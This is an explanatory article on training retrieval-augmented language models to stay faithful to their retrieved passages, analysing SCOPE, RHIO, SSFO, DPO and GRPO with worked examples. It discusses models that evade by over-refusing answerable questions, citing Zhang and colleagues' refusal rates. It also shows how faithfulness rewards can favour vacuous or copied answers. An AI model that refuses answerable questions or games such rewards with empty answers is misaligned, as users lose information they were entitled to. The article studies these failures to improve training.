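# Self-supervised training for faithfulness to retrieved documents, and the risk of evasive answers

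## What makes an answer faithful to its documents, and what makes it evasive?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions with a search system and a language model. The search system, or retriever, uses the question to fetch passages from a collection of documents. The language model, or generator, then writes an answer given the question and the passages. Search engines and assistants work this way because the documents can be newer than the model's training data and readers can check the answer against the passages.

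That check often finds claims that no passage supports. Developers can train models to make fewer of them, but a model can also avoid unsupported claims by declining to answer or by writing sentences that tell the reader nothing. Counting unsupported claims does not distinguish these evasive answers from good ones.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their retriever searched 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia and passed the best few to a generator with 400 million parameters. The system had two memories, the generator's weights and the document index, which the system's owners could replace when the world changed. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, with no passage in its input.

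### Five answers to one question

Suppose a user asks: "When was Bob Marley's home converted into a museum?" The retriever returns two passages.

- Passage A: The Bob Marley Museum in Kingston, Jamaica, occupies the house where the singer lived.
- Passage B: The Bob Marley Museum opened on 11 May 1986.

| Answer | Support in the passages | True? | Gives the right date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and full: "Marley's home in Kingston opened as a museum on 11 May 1986." | Full | Yes | Yes |
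| True but unsupported: "It opened on 11 May 1986. That was the fifth anniversary of Marley's death." | First sentence only | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong: "It opened in 1987." | None; passage B contradicts it | No | No |
| Over-refusing: "The passages do not contain the date." | None; passage B has the date | No | No |
| Vacuous: "Bob Marley's home was converted into a museum." | Full | Yes | No |

The question and the wrong date come from a real case, though the passages are invented. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, gave the year as 1987. The three pages linked beneath that answer were poor evidence for any date. A Facebook post gave no date, a travel blog gave an inexact one, and a Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987.

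Two of the five answers contain unfaithful claims. The year 1987 contradicts a passage. The remark about the anniversary contradicts neither passage, but a reader cannot verify it from them. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) call the contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and the unverifiable addition an extrinsic one.

### Faithfulness and truth

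An answer is faithful to the extent that the passages support its claims. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual test. A sentence *s* is attributable to passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*". The judge first fills in whatever the sentence leaves to context, so "It opened on 11 May 1986" becomes a statement about the Bob Marley Museum. The test allows some inference. In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first solo album, so a hearer may work out that he was 25 when it came out.

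Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test and left the trustworthiness of sources to separate measures. If passage B misprinted 1986 as 1987, then 1987 would be the faithful answer and 1986 would be unfaithful.

An answer can be unfaithful to its passages even when its claims are true. An example in *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) helps show why this is a problem. A patient table lists a 45-year-old man with pneumonia and gives his treatment only as "antibiotics", but one generated summary says he is taking amoxicillin. *SCOPE* classes this summary as unfaithful but factual, because amoxicillin is a common prescription for pneumonia. "Factual" is generous, since the table doesn't show which drug he received and the prescription in the summary is therefore invented.

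The two properties can even move in opposite directions. For the article on AI Overviews, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved the product to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that their linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures imply that the share of searches returning an answer both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble what people look up. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI system, which can err. These problems cast doubt on the individual percentages, but less on the change between them, because Oumi gave both versions the same test.

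### Informativeness, refusal and copying

The vacuous answer in the table passes the "according to" test but is useless. It lacks informativeness, which is how much the answer conveys of what the reader asked for and the passages support. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests for vacuity automatically by running the support test again with the question in place of the passages. A sentence that still passes, such as "The song was released." in reply to a question about a song, needed no evidence beyond the question.

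An evasive answer withholds what the passages support, whether by declining, saying very little or only restating the question. A refusal is therefore evasive only when the passages contain the answer. Without passage B, "The passages do not contain the date" would be the best answer, and "11 May 1986" would be over-answering, even though it would still be true.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that gave 39 models each question twice, once with sufficient passages and once with the key information removed or blurred. Llama-3.1-8B answered 49% of the questions it should have declined and declined 9% of those it should have answered. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 12% and 48%. A test with only the insufficient passages would make Olmo look much more faithful than Llama, because it would miss the answerable questions that Olmo declined.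 Olmo is unusual, since over-answering was the larger fault in 35 of the 39 models.

Some answers combine refusal with error. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's system answered that there was no record of his induction, yet it linked to the organisation's own page, which lists him. This resembles a refusal because it withholds what the source contains, but it also makes a false claim, and a reader will take it to mean that he was never inducted.

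Copying is a different shortcut. Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied when at least half of its words lie in verbatim runs of five words or more from the passages, and as authored otherwise. A model that pastes in passage B has not evaded the question, because it has given the reader the date. But the pasted sentence gets its reliability from the source, so its support is no evidence that the model can ground a sentence of its own. By human labels on RAGTruth, a corpus of model responses, 12.2% of authored sentences lacked support, against 1.9% of copied ones. Any score that counts supported sentences will therefore tend to rise as a model pastes more. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary faithfulness reward already produces verbatim quotation for applications that prefer it. But most questions require someone to combine pieces of information, and in the Marley case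 a reader given only passage B would not learn that the museum is the singer's house.

### Why models leave their passages

A generator can draw a claim from the retrieved passages or from the parametric knowledge stored in its weights, and nothing in its design keeps the two apart. In *SSFO*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute unfaithful answers to parametric knowledge that interferes with the passages, especially where that knowledge is thin or out of date. Lewis and colleagues had already observed a generator drawing on its weights. When their system wrote the title "The Sun Also Rises", one retrieved document strongly influenced the first word but had little effect on the rest. When they gave the generator only the opening "The Sun", without any documents, it completed the title from its weights.

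In 2020, answering correctly without support from the retrieved documents looked like a strength. On one set of questions, a system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document held the answer, where a system that only extracts text would have scored zero. Zhang and colleagues measure the same behaviour in models explicitly told to use only the retrieved passages, and call it internal knowledge leakage. All 39 models they tested did this to some extent, and within most model families the larger models did it more. This is useful for general-knowledge questions but hazardous for a question about the terms of a particular contract, because the reader cannot see which claims came from the document.

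Research is less settled on what models do when passages conflict with memory. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, says that models often ignore context that contradicts what they learned in training. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reviews more mixed findings. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in passages and found that models tended to answer from memory. Xie and colleagues replied in 2024 that the swaps were crude, and that leading models readily follow contrary evidence when it is coherent and convincing.

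Newer figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the problem may remain. Gemma-4-31B answered 85% of one set of questions correctly from the original passages, but 42% when altered passages supported a different, counterfactual answer. The alterations may have been unconvincing, in which case Xie's reply would apply here too. The case of missing evidence is clearer. The same review cites 2025 work by Joren and colleagues in which strong models, given insufficient passages, often made something up when they should have declined to answer.

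### What human labels cost

The direct remedy would be to have people mark unsupported claims and to train on those marks, but this is slow and people disagree about what to mark. In the pilot for *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for RAG, three annotators judged ten English answers sentence by sentence. Even after the team shortened the list of error types, agreement was only 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It reached 0.81 after further rounds of calibration and new guidelines. The team also had to rework its separate relevance labels, which record whether a sentence answers the question, adds context or is unrelated to the question.

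Checking an answer against its documents is harder when the documents are long, and an unsupported detail is easy to miss in a long answer. Chen and colleagues at Amazon built a benchmark, TRIVIA+, whose passages average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000. They collected up to six labels for each sample.

Labeling costs look modest. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) estimates that the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost roughly $3,000 to label, with two annotators per response at $25 an hour. The annotators agreed on 78.8% of the exact spans. Having GPT-4o label the paper's own dataset cost $535. Repeated labeling is probably the larger expense. Duong and colleagues point out that annotations may not transfer from one domain to another, and labels on one model's mistakes are a poor guide to its successor's mistakes. Using a stronger model as the annotator is cheaper, but such a model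 has to be available, and the trained model inherits the annotator's errors.

### Signals that need no labels, or fewer

A self-supervised training signal comes from the model's own outputs or from automatic changes to data, without human labels or judgements from a stronger model. Some methods called self-supervised follow this definition more strictly than others.

At the strict end, training uses no labels. Tang and colleagues have the model answer each question with and without the passages, and treat the answer with passages as the better one. A few hundred such pairs are enough for their method. It assumes that an answer is more faithful when the model has the passages. They claim only that this is generally true, and they describe the better answer as imperfect.

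A looser approach reuses reference answers. Many datasets pair each input with a human-written text, which Duong and colleagues use as the good example. The model generates the bad examples through a procedure that mixes in words produced without access to the input. Nobody labels faithfulness, but the method depends on the quality of the references. If a reference contains a detail that the input lacks, training rewards the model for inventing such details.

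Using an outside support checker to score answers is furthest from the strict sense. A support checker is a model that takes passages and a sentence and estimates the probability that the passages support the sentence. Pham and colleagues use a checker with seven billion parameters and count a sentence as supported if the estimate is at least 0.5. An answer's faithfulness reward is the share of its sentences that pass. The true but unsupported answer about the museum earns 0.5 because one of its two sentences passes. No person labels anything during training, but any labels or stronger models used to build the checker indirectly affect the reward.

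Checkers also make mistakes, and make more of them on realistic material. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on labelled examples and measured it by F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct. The detector scored 99.6% on a benchmark of errors that a model had been asked to produce, but between 66% and 69% on errors that models had made without being asked to.

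### From signal to training: DPO and GRPO

A signal that ranks one answer above another yields preference pairs, and the common way to train on them is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For an input *x*, here the question with its passages, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

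$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the probability of an answer *y* to the input *x* under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. It measures how much more or less likely training has made that answer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference; a larger value keeps it closer.

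Suppose the preferred answer is "11 May 1986", the rejected one is "1987", and $\beta$ is 0.5. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the logarithms become 0.69 and −0.69. Half their difference is 0.69, $\sigma(0.69)$ is 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update weights each pair by how badly the model still ranks it, and here the weight drops from one half to one third.

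The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the preferred answer had fallen to half its original probability and the rejected one to an eighth, the loss would be the same 0.41, even though the preferred answer had become less likely than before. The formula also has no term for whether the documents support an answer. The model learns whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, so if the preferred answers are also shorter or vaguer, it can learn to write shorter or vaguer answers.

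Where the signal is a score, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) can use it directly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this reinforcement learning method for mathematical problems. The model writes a group of answers to one question, each answer receives a reward, and the method computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The objective also penalises drift from a reference model.

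If four answers from the Marley table are each rewarded by their share of supported sentences, the full answer gets 1, the vacuous one 1, the true but unsupported one 0.5 and the wrong one 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so the advantages are 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training therefore reinforces the vacuous answer as strongly as the full one. Every word of an answer also shares its advantage, so training makes the correct and well-supported sentence "It opened on 11 May 1986" less likely, along with the remark about the anniversary in the same answer.

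*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where the sampled answers hardly differ. If three answers earn 1 and a fourth, with nine of its ten sentences supported, earns 0.9, the fourth receives an advantage of −1.73, which pushes it down harder than the answer with the plainly wrong date.

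## How can a model be made to write realistic unfaithful answers?

Preference training needs a rejected answer for every input. Developers can create these answers deliberately, by editing good text or interfering with a model as it generates text, so they know which of two answers should be worse without labelling them. It is hard to produce mistakes that resemble those a model makes on its own. Much of this work began with summarization, where the source is an article instead of retrieved passages.

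### Editing names and numbers

Kryscinski, McCann and colleagues generated errors by rule in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019). Their program took sentences from news articles and swapped a name or number for another from the same article, changed a pronoun, or added a negation. In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Other changes, such as translating a sentence into another language and back, kept the meaning. The program could therefore label every sentence it made, and the team trained a checker called FactCC on the results. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports a weighted accuracy of 72.88% for FactCC, about 20% above an earlier kind of checker, and notes that FactCC fails on summaries that reword their source heavily.

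In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) used bad summaries to train the summariser itself. Their contrastive objective pulls the model's internal representations of good summaries together and pushes those of bad summaries away. They tried several ways of producing bad summaries. For a reference summary about an owl found in Flintshire, an entity swap replaces Flintshire with Bettisfield, another place in the article. Mask-and-fill blanks out the place and has a language model fill the gap without seeing the article, which produced "a field in South Yorkshire". Regeneration keeps the words before the place name and has a summariser write the rest.

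Cao and Wang's last method collects the summariser's own outputs, unedited, and keeps those in which the first token of a name or number had a low probability. They had noticed that invented names tend to start with such tokens. In one summary of a football match, the first token of the invented opponent "Manchester City" had a probability of 0.10. "Wayne", the correct first name of a player whom the article called only Rooney, had a probability of 0.92.

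*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) still swaps entities, but in the passage instead of the answer. The questions and passages come from two collections, SQuAD and TriviaQA. A program finds the name, date or number that answers the question, draws another of the same type from a bank of 76,953, and substitutes it for the original throughout the passage. In a passage about Lourdes, the Virgin Mary now appears to "Kiyomori" instead of Saint Bernadette Soubirous. "Kiyomori" becomes the faithful answer, and the true answer, which a model relying on its memory would give, becomes unfaithful. The program turned 174,640 questions into 99,094 samples in about five and a half hours without a graphics processor. Most of the questions it dropped had answers that were not names, dates or numbers.

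Some of the altered passages are odd. One has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and pronouns are left unchanged when a man's name replaces a woman's. Another printed sample lists Sri Lanka as the faithful answer, but in the snippet beside it the rufiyaa is still the currency of the Maldives. All 200 samples in the published audit passed, but they came only from SQuAD, while the David Soul and Sri Lanka examples come from TriviaQA. Xie and colleagues' complaint about crude swaps therefore applies here. Ju and colleagues have not yet reported training a model on the data, so its value is unknown. Every altered passage is also meant to contain its new answer, so a model trained on the data would get no practice in declining when it should.

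### Why crude edits teach little

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) tested whether checkers trained on artificial errors can detect real ones. The checkers scored over 90% on new artificial errors but about 75% on real summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, a news dataset. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that reword the text heavily, the same kinds of checker scored between 51% and 54%, where guessing would score 50%. Training on only 2,000 human-labeled summaries raised the best score to 78.7%.

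The artificial errors differed in kind from real ones. On XSum, 60% of the errors made by BART, a leading summariser of the time, added information that was not in the article. Swapping names within an article can't produce such errors because it only garbles what is already there. Real mistakes also vary with the task. The best checker trained on human labels from XSum scored only 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail.

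These experiments concern checkers, but a model that learns to write from the same examples faces a similar problem. If each bad example contains one swapped name, the model can reduce its loss by avoiding swapped names without correcting its other errors. *CLIFF* offers weak support for this. Its main measure, QuestEval, generates questions from the article and the summary and tests whether each text answers the questions drawn from the other. On XSum, BART scored 33.09 when trained without bad examples, 33.30 with entity swaps as bad examples and 33.35 with its own low-confidence summaries. The order fits the argument, but the differences are tiny.

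Human judges saw a clearer effect when they compared summaries from the model trained on low-confidence examples with those of the ordinary summariser. On XSum, they rated 31.3% of the new summaries more factual and 7.0% less factual. They rated 8.7% more informative and 13.0% less informative, with the rest tied. That 8.7% was the highest share of more informative summaries among the four methods judged. On CNN/Daily Mail, the same method improved both factuality and informativeness. So the trade-off between faithfulness and content was already visible in 2021, though it was small and appeared on only one of the two datasets.

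### SCOPE: mixing in a model without the input

In *SCOPE*, Duong and colleagues tried to generate the kind of errors a model makes when its general knowledge interferes with its input. They worked on summaries and data-to-text tasks, in which a model describes a table or a set of facts. The method has three steps.

1. Split the training data in half and fine-tune a pre-trained model on one half, so that it learns to write the human reference text for each input.
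2. For every input in the other half, write a bad text token by token. With probability $\alpha$, take the next token from the original pre-trained model, which receives the words written so far but not the input. Otherwise take it from the fine-tuned model, which receives both.
3. Train the fine-tuned model with DPO on the second half, with the reference text as the preferred answer and the mixed text as the rejected one.

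Half the data is enough for the first step. On ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables with highlighted cells to describe, a model tuned on half the data scored 45.6 for faithfulness, compared with 46.0 for one tuned on all of it.

In symbols, for an input *c* and a bad text *y*, each token comes from

$$y_t \sim (1-\alpha_t)\,p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, c) + \alpha_t\,p_{\text{free}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})$$

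where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written and $\alpha_t$ is 1 with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. The pre-trained model, $p_{\text{free}}$, supplies whatever usually follows such words. The fine-tuned model must then continue from the result, so one stray token can pull the rest of the sentence away from the input. The text should stay fairly fluent, since both models write fluently on their own.

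### Choosing the amount of noise

One ToTTo table lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, in office from December 1874. With $\alpha$ at 0, the method wrote a correct sentence. At 0.1 it added that he was "the first governor elected by popular vote", which the table does not support. At 0.5 it called him the 7th governor, moved the start of his term to 1974, and added a party and a seat in Congress. At 0.8 it wrote about a Japanese amateur astronomer instead of Chamberlain.

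When $\alpha$ is low, many of the examples meant to be bad aren't. At 0.1, about 12% of 20-token texts would contain no token from the pre-trained model ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$), and many of the tokens it does supply will be ones the fine-tuned model would have chosen anyway. DPO then has to separate two nearly identical texts. Duong and colleagues found that training lowered the probability of both, including the reference, as DPO's loss permits. The model also began to repeat itself, and BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, fell sharply.

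When $\alpha$ is high, the pairs are too easy. A model can tell a description of a governor from a remark about an astronomer without checking any detail against the table. DPO gives such pairs little weight once the model ranks them correctly, so the model soon stops learning from them. The scores returned to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

When $\alpha$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the bad text stays on the subject but gets details wrong. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 on ToTTo, faithfulness was highest, and the probability of the reference texts held steady while that of the bad texts fell gradually. The same pattern appeared on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The best value varied from 0.4 for medical abstracts to 0.6 for restaurant descriptions, so each new task needs its own search for $\alpha$. Duong and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the same automatic faithfulness scores that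 they later reported on the test data, though they tuned the competing methods in the same way.

### SCOPE's results, and its lower ROUGE scores

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on all the data with *SCOPE*. For ToTTo, the NLI score uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The score covers both facts missing from the description and unsupported additions, and takes the worst result. PARENT recall measures how much of the table's wording appears in the description. For XSum, AlignScore estimates how well the article supports the summary, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words, allowing gaps, that the summary shares with the human reference.

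| Task and measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| ToTTo, NLI score | 46.42 | 51.88 |
| ToTTo, PARENT recall | 80.55 | 86.11 |
| XSum, AlignScore | 56.25 | 65.10 |
| XSum, QuestEval | 31.99 | 38.76 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 34.92 | 27.58 |

Duong and colleagues also rebuilt *CLIFF* for the same model, using mask-and-fill edits. It had an NLI score of only 46.69 and an AlignScore of 57.46 on ToTTo. This suggests that edited examples do little for larger models, but the two methods also use different training objectives, so the examples may not explain the whole gap.

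Human judgments agreed with the automatic scores on ToTTo. Five annotators each compared 25 pairs of descriptions, 125 in all, without knowing which model wrote which. They judged *SCOPE*'s description more faithful in 50 pairs and the ordinary model's in 19. The other 56 were ties, including pairs where both descriptions contained an error. The annotators were asked to judge only faithfulness, so the test did not measure usefulness.

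ROUGE-L fell by more than seven points, which could mean that the summaries lost content. On ToTTo there is good evidence against such a loss, because PARENT recall rose by more than five points. The descriptions therefore repeated more of the table, and the model could not have raised its NLI score by leaving facts out. PARENT recall favours text that repeats the table's own words, but it would have fallen if the model had become evasive.

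The evidence from XSum is less clear because its references are poor targets for a faithful summary. Goyal and Durrett cite a finding by Maynez and colleagues that 75% of them are noisy or contain unsupported claims. A model that stops inventing details will match such references less often. For example, one article reported that the football club Bristol City had lost at Nottingham Forest but did not give the score. The ordinary model wrote that they lost 2–0, and its summary had a ROUGE-L of 42.10 and an AlignScore of 4.0. *SCOPE*'s summary had a ROUGE-L of 21.87 and an AlignScore of 86.5.

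That summary also shows another reason for the drop. In it, the club's manager "'hurts' to be 'ashamed' of his side's 'horrendous' recent Championship run", a string of quotations from the article. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that their model tends to quote directly on XSum, while the references paraphrase. Some of the gain in AlignScore may therefore come from copying, which Pham and colleagues found to be much safer than writing a new sentence. AlignScore can also miss errors. A summary about a footballer's transfer scored 82.65 even though it included a first name for the player that isn't in the article.

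The rise in QuestEval makes a large loss of content unlikely, since half of that score depends on whether the summary answers questions about the article. But no human raters judged how much the XSum summaries conveyed. The training pairs did little to encourage evasive answers, because the preferred text was always a human-written description or summary, never a refusal.

Two other results are relevant to retrieval-augmented question answering. The most similar task tested was FeTaQA, which involves answering questions about tables. *SCOPE* raised the NLI score there from 39.06 to 42.97, but GPT-4 judged its answers more faithful in 30% of cases and less faithful in 25%, a narrower margin than on the other tasks. Duong and colleagues also applied *SCOPE* to a model trained to follow general instructions. AlignScore on XSum and the NLI score on ToTTo each rose by only 1.9 points. The method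 seems to help most when a developer trains a model for one narrow task.

### RHIO: switching off the heads that copy from the passages

In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) work on long-form question answering with retrieved documents. Their method, RHIO, disturbs the model's internals rather than its choice of words. Language models contain many attention heads, which control how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Wu and colleagues had earlier found that some of these, called retrieval heads, copy information from the input into the output.

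Switching off these heads makes a model much less faithful. Llama-2-7B-Chat's faithfulness score on one set of questions fell from 80.1 to 35.9 with its 100 strongest retrieval heads off, but only to 77.1 with 100 randomly chosen other heads off. Huang and colleagues also sorted the errors by hand and compared them with 50 unfaithful answers from the intact model. In both groups, the most common error was an answer that began with supported content and ended with invented content, and the second most common was an answer that was entirely invented. This similarity is the main evidence that the method produces realistic mistakes, although the sample is small.

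RHIO generated unfaithful answers to 5,677 questions by switching off 100 of the model's attention heads. The faithful answers came from a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so only the unfaithful half of the data is self-supervised. RHIO then trains the model on both kinds of answer with standard fine-tuning rather than DPO, putting a POS tag before the faithful answers and a NEG tag before the unfaithful ones. The trained model can write either kind of answer, depending on the tag.

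When answering, RHIO runs the model with each tag and contrasts the two. Let $\ell_{\text{POS}}(y)$ and $\ell_{\text{NEG}}(y)$ be the scores that the model gives a possible next token *y* under each tag. The final score is

$$\ell(y) = (1+w)\,\ell_{\text{POS}}(y) - w\,\ell_{\text{NEG}}(y)$$

with *w* set to 0.2. The model then turns the final scores into probabilities. In the Marley example, suppose "1986" scores 2.0 with POS and 1.0 with NEG, while "1987" scores 1.8 and 2.3. The final scores are 2.2 and 1.7. The lead of the right year grows from 0.2 to 0.5, which makes it 1.65 times as likely as the wrong year instead of 1.22 times. The contrast counts against tokens that are typical of the model's unfaithful answers.

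Huang and colleagues tested RHIO on five sets of questions whose documents contain enough information for an answer. A support checker scored each sentence. Average faithfulness rose from 72.98 to 82.35 for Llama-2-7B, about the same as GPT-4o's 82.33. On ELI5-WebGPT, which has everyday questions that need long explanations, they also measured claim recall, the share of claims in a human answer that the model's answer covers. ChatGPT split the human answer into claims.

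| Model | Method | Faithfulness | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Good answers only | 73.25 | 47.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | Good and bad answers with tags | 79.00 | 43.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | Tags and contrast (full RHIO) | 82.51 | 42.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | Good answers only | 71.61 | 47.72 |
| Llama-2-13B | Good and bad answers with tags | 79.54 | 48.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | Tags and contrast (full RHIO) | 82.94 | 42.84 |

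The smaller model gained more than nine points of faithfulness and lost almost six of claim recall. Most of that recall loss came with the tagged training. The larger model's recall did not fall at that stage, but it did when the contrast was added. With one run of each, it is hard to say which component is responsible. Faithfulness does not require low recall, since GPT-4o, a far stronger model, scored 81.00 for faithfulness and 59.04 for recall on the same questions.

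Two human annotators, by contrast, found that RHIO made answers more complete. They rated a total of 200 answers from four systems on how fully each used the relevant information in the documents. On a five-point scale, the 13B model scored 3.2 when trained on good answers only and 3.8 with RHIO, while GPT-4o scored 4.2. The annotators also found 87.5% of RHIO's statements fully supported, up from 76.8%.

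Both findings can be true, because an answer can use its documents well and still miss many of the claims one person chose to write. The annotators compared each answer with the documents, while claim recall compares it with that person's claims. The ratings also covered all five sets of questions, and the loss of recall comes from one. For the 7B model, scores on the other four, which mostly measure overlap with reference answers, rose on two and fell on two. RHIO probably makes some long explanations less complete, but there is no sign of a general shift toward short or empty answers.

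### Whose mistakes teach most

In the RHIO experiments, Huang and colleagues compared several ways of producing unfaithful answers. They had a large model replace names or relations in good answers, but training on these answers improved faithfulness only marginally. They also prompted the Llama-2 models to write unfaithful answers, which worked less well than switching off retrieval heads. The prompted answers were mostly inventions unrelated to the documents, whereas real mistakes usually mix supported and invented content.

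Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B each became more faithful when trained on their own bad answers than when trained on the other's. Huang and colleagues suggest that each model has its own characteristic errors. *CLIFF* similarly found a small advantage in using a summariser's own low-confidence outputs. The evidence is still thin, since it rests on two sizes of one model family and a few summarisers.

A model's own mistakes can still be too severe to be useful. Switching off 100 heads worked better than switching off 50, but faithfulness declined at 150. Huang and colleagues suspect this was because the answers became incoherent. *SCOPE* had the same problem at high values of $\alpha$.

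Kebir, Guigue and colleagues (2026), in *RAC*, adapted *SCOPE* to conversational search. Their system answers an ambiguous query with a clarifying question, which should offer only choices that the retrieved passages cover. They kept the token-by-token mixing but replaced the raw pre-trained model, which lacks the passages, with one fine-tuned to write clarifying questions from the query alone.

On ClariQ, a set of ambiguous queries, preference training helped only when the bad examples came from the query-only model. Ordinary fine-tuning with passages gave an AlignScore of 51.32. Preference training raised it to 52.41 with bad examples from the query-only model but lowered it to 50.81 with bad examples from the raw model. PARENT recall moved the same way, from 53.15 up to 55.77 or down to 50.73. The raw model's output often did not look like a clarifying question, so the trained model could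 reject it for its form. A question from the query-only model has the right form but may ask about something the passages do not cover.

Kebir and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.7, above *SCOPE*'s best range, perhaps because a model given the query strays less with each token. Some of their bad examples still have faults other than unfaithfulness. One, about a skin condition, reads "What works to treat this", which is more vague than unfaithful. Another, at a slightly lower $\alpha$, is ungrammatical. DPO cannot separate unfaithfulness from these other faults, so part of the training may go into grammar. Across all four datasets, AlignScore rose by a modest 1.1 to 2.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning and ROUGE-L fell by 0.7 to 1.6, a much milder version of what happened to *SCOPE* on XSum.

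Mixing two models token by token may be unnecessary, because a model given the question without the passages already writes fluent answers on the right subject. Tang and colleagues use such answers whole as their rejected examples.

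## What can be learned by comparing answers written with and without the documents?

Tang and colleagues call their method self-supervised faithfulness optimization, or SSFO. It builds each preference pair from one question and its passages:

1. The model answers the question with the passages in its input. This becomes the preferred answer.
2. The same model answers the question alone, so it can draw only on parametric knowledge. This becomes the rejected answer.
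3. DPO trains the model on the pair, with the passages in the input for both answers.

The last step is meant to stop the model from giving its remembered answer when it has passages to read, even though it wrote the rejected answer without any. If DPO scored the rejected answer on the question alone, training would change what the model writes from memory and might not change how it uses passages.

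To build the training set, Tang and colleagues randomly drew 900 questions with passages from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web passages. Both prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was unsure, and the team discarded those replies. They trained on about 800 pairs. They don't describe checking whether each passage answered its question.

One pair concerns how to clean a computer screen safely. With passages, the model recommends a microfibre cloth and warns against paper towels. From memory, it also recommends a soft or microfibre cloth, but it warns against liquids and chemicals. Neither answer is bad advice, and they differ mainly in where the advice comes from. They also differ in style, although Tang and colleagues argue that such pairs have no distracting difference in style because one model wrote both answers. The preferred answer, written with the passages,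 opens with "Based on the passages" and uses a numbered list. The rejected one does neither, so DPO can also train the model to adopt those habits.

### Learning from an imperfect answer

The preferred answer is often flawed, since a model given passages still mixes in information from its training. Fine-tuning on these answers alone would mostly teach the model to write as it already does. DPO can do better because it trains the model on the difference between two answers.

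In the Marley example, suppose the model writes "It opened on 11 May 1986 and draws many tourists" with the passages and "It opened in 1987 and draws many tourists" without them. The passages don't mention tourists, so the preferred answer is only partly faithful. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Because the remark about tourists is in both, the two effects on it largely cancel, and most of the net effect is on the date.

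This fails when a flaw appears only in the preferred answer. If the model had mentioned tourists only when it had the passages, DPO would make the remark more likely. SSFO can therefore tolerate flawed answers, but only if the preferred answers are, on average, more faithful to the passages than the rejected ones.

The comparison teaches little when the model can already answer the question from memory, because both answers then give the same facts. They differ only in wording, such as the opening "Based on the passages".

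### Likelihood displacement

During SSFO training, the preferred and rejected answers both became less likely, as they did in *SCOPE* when the bad examples were too similar to the good ones. The lost probability goes to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if those other answers are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

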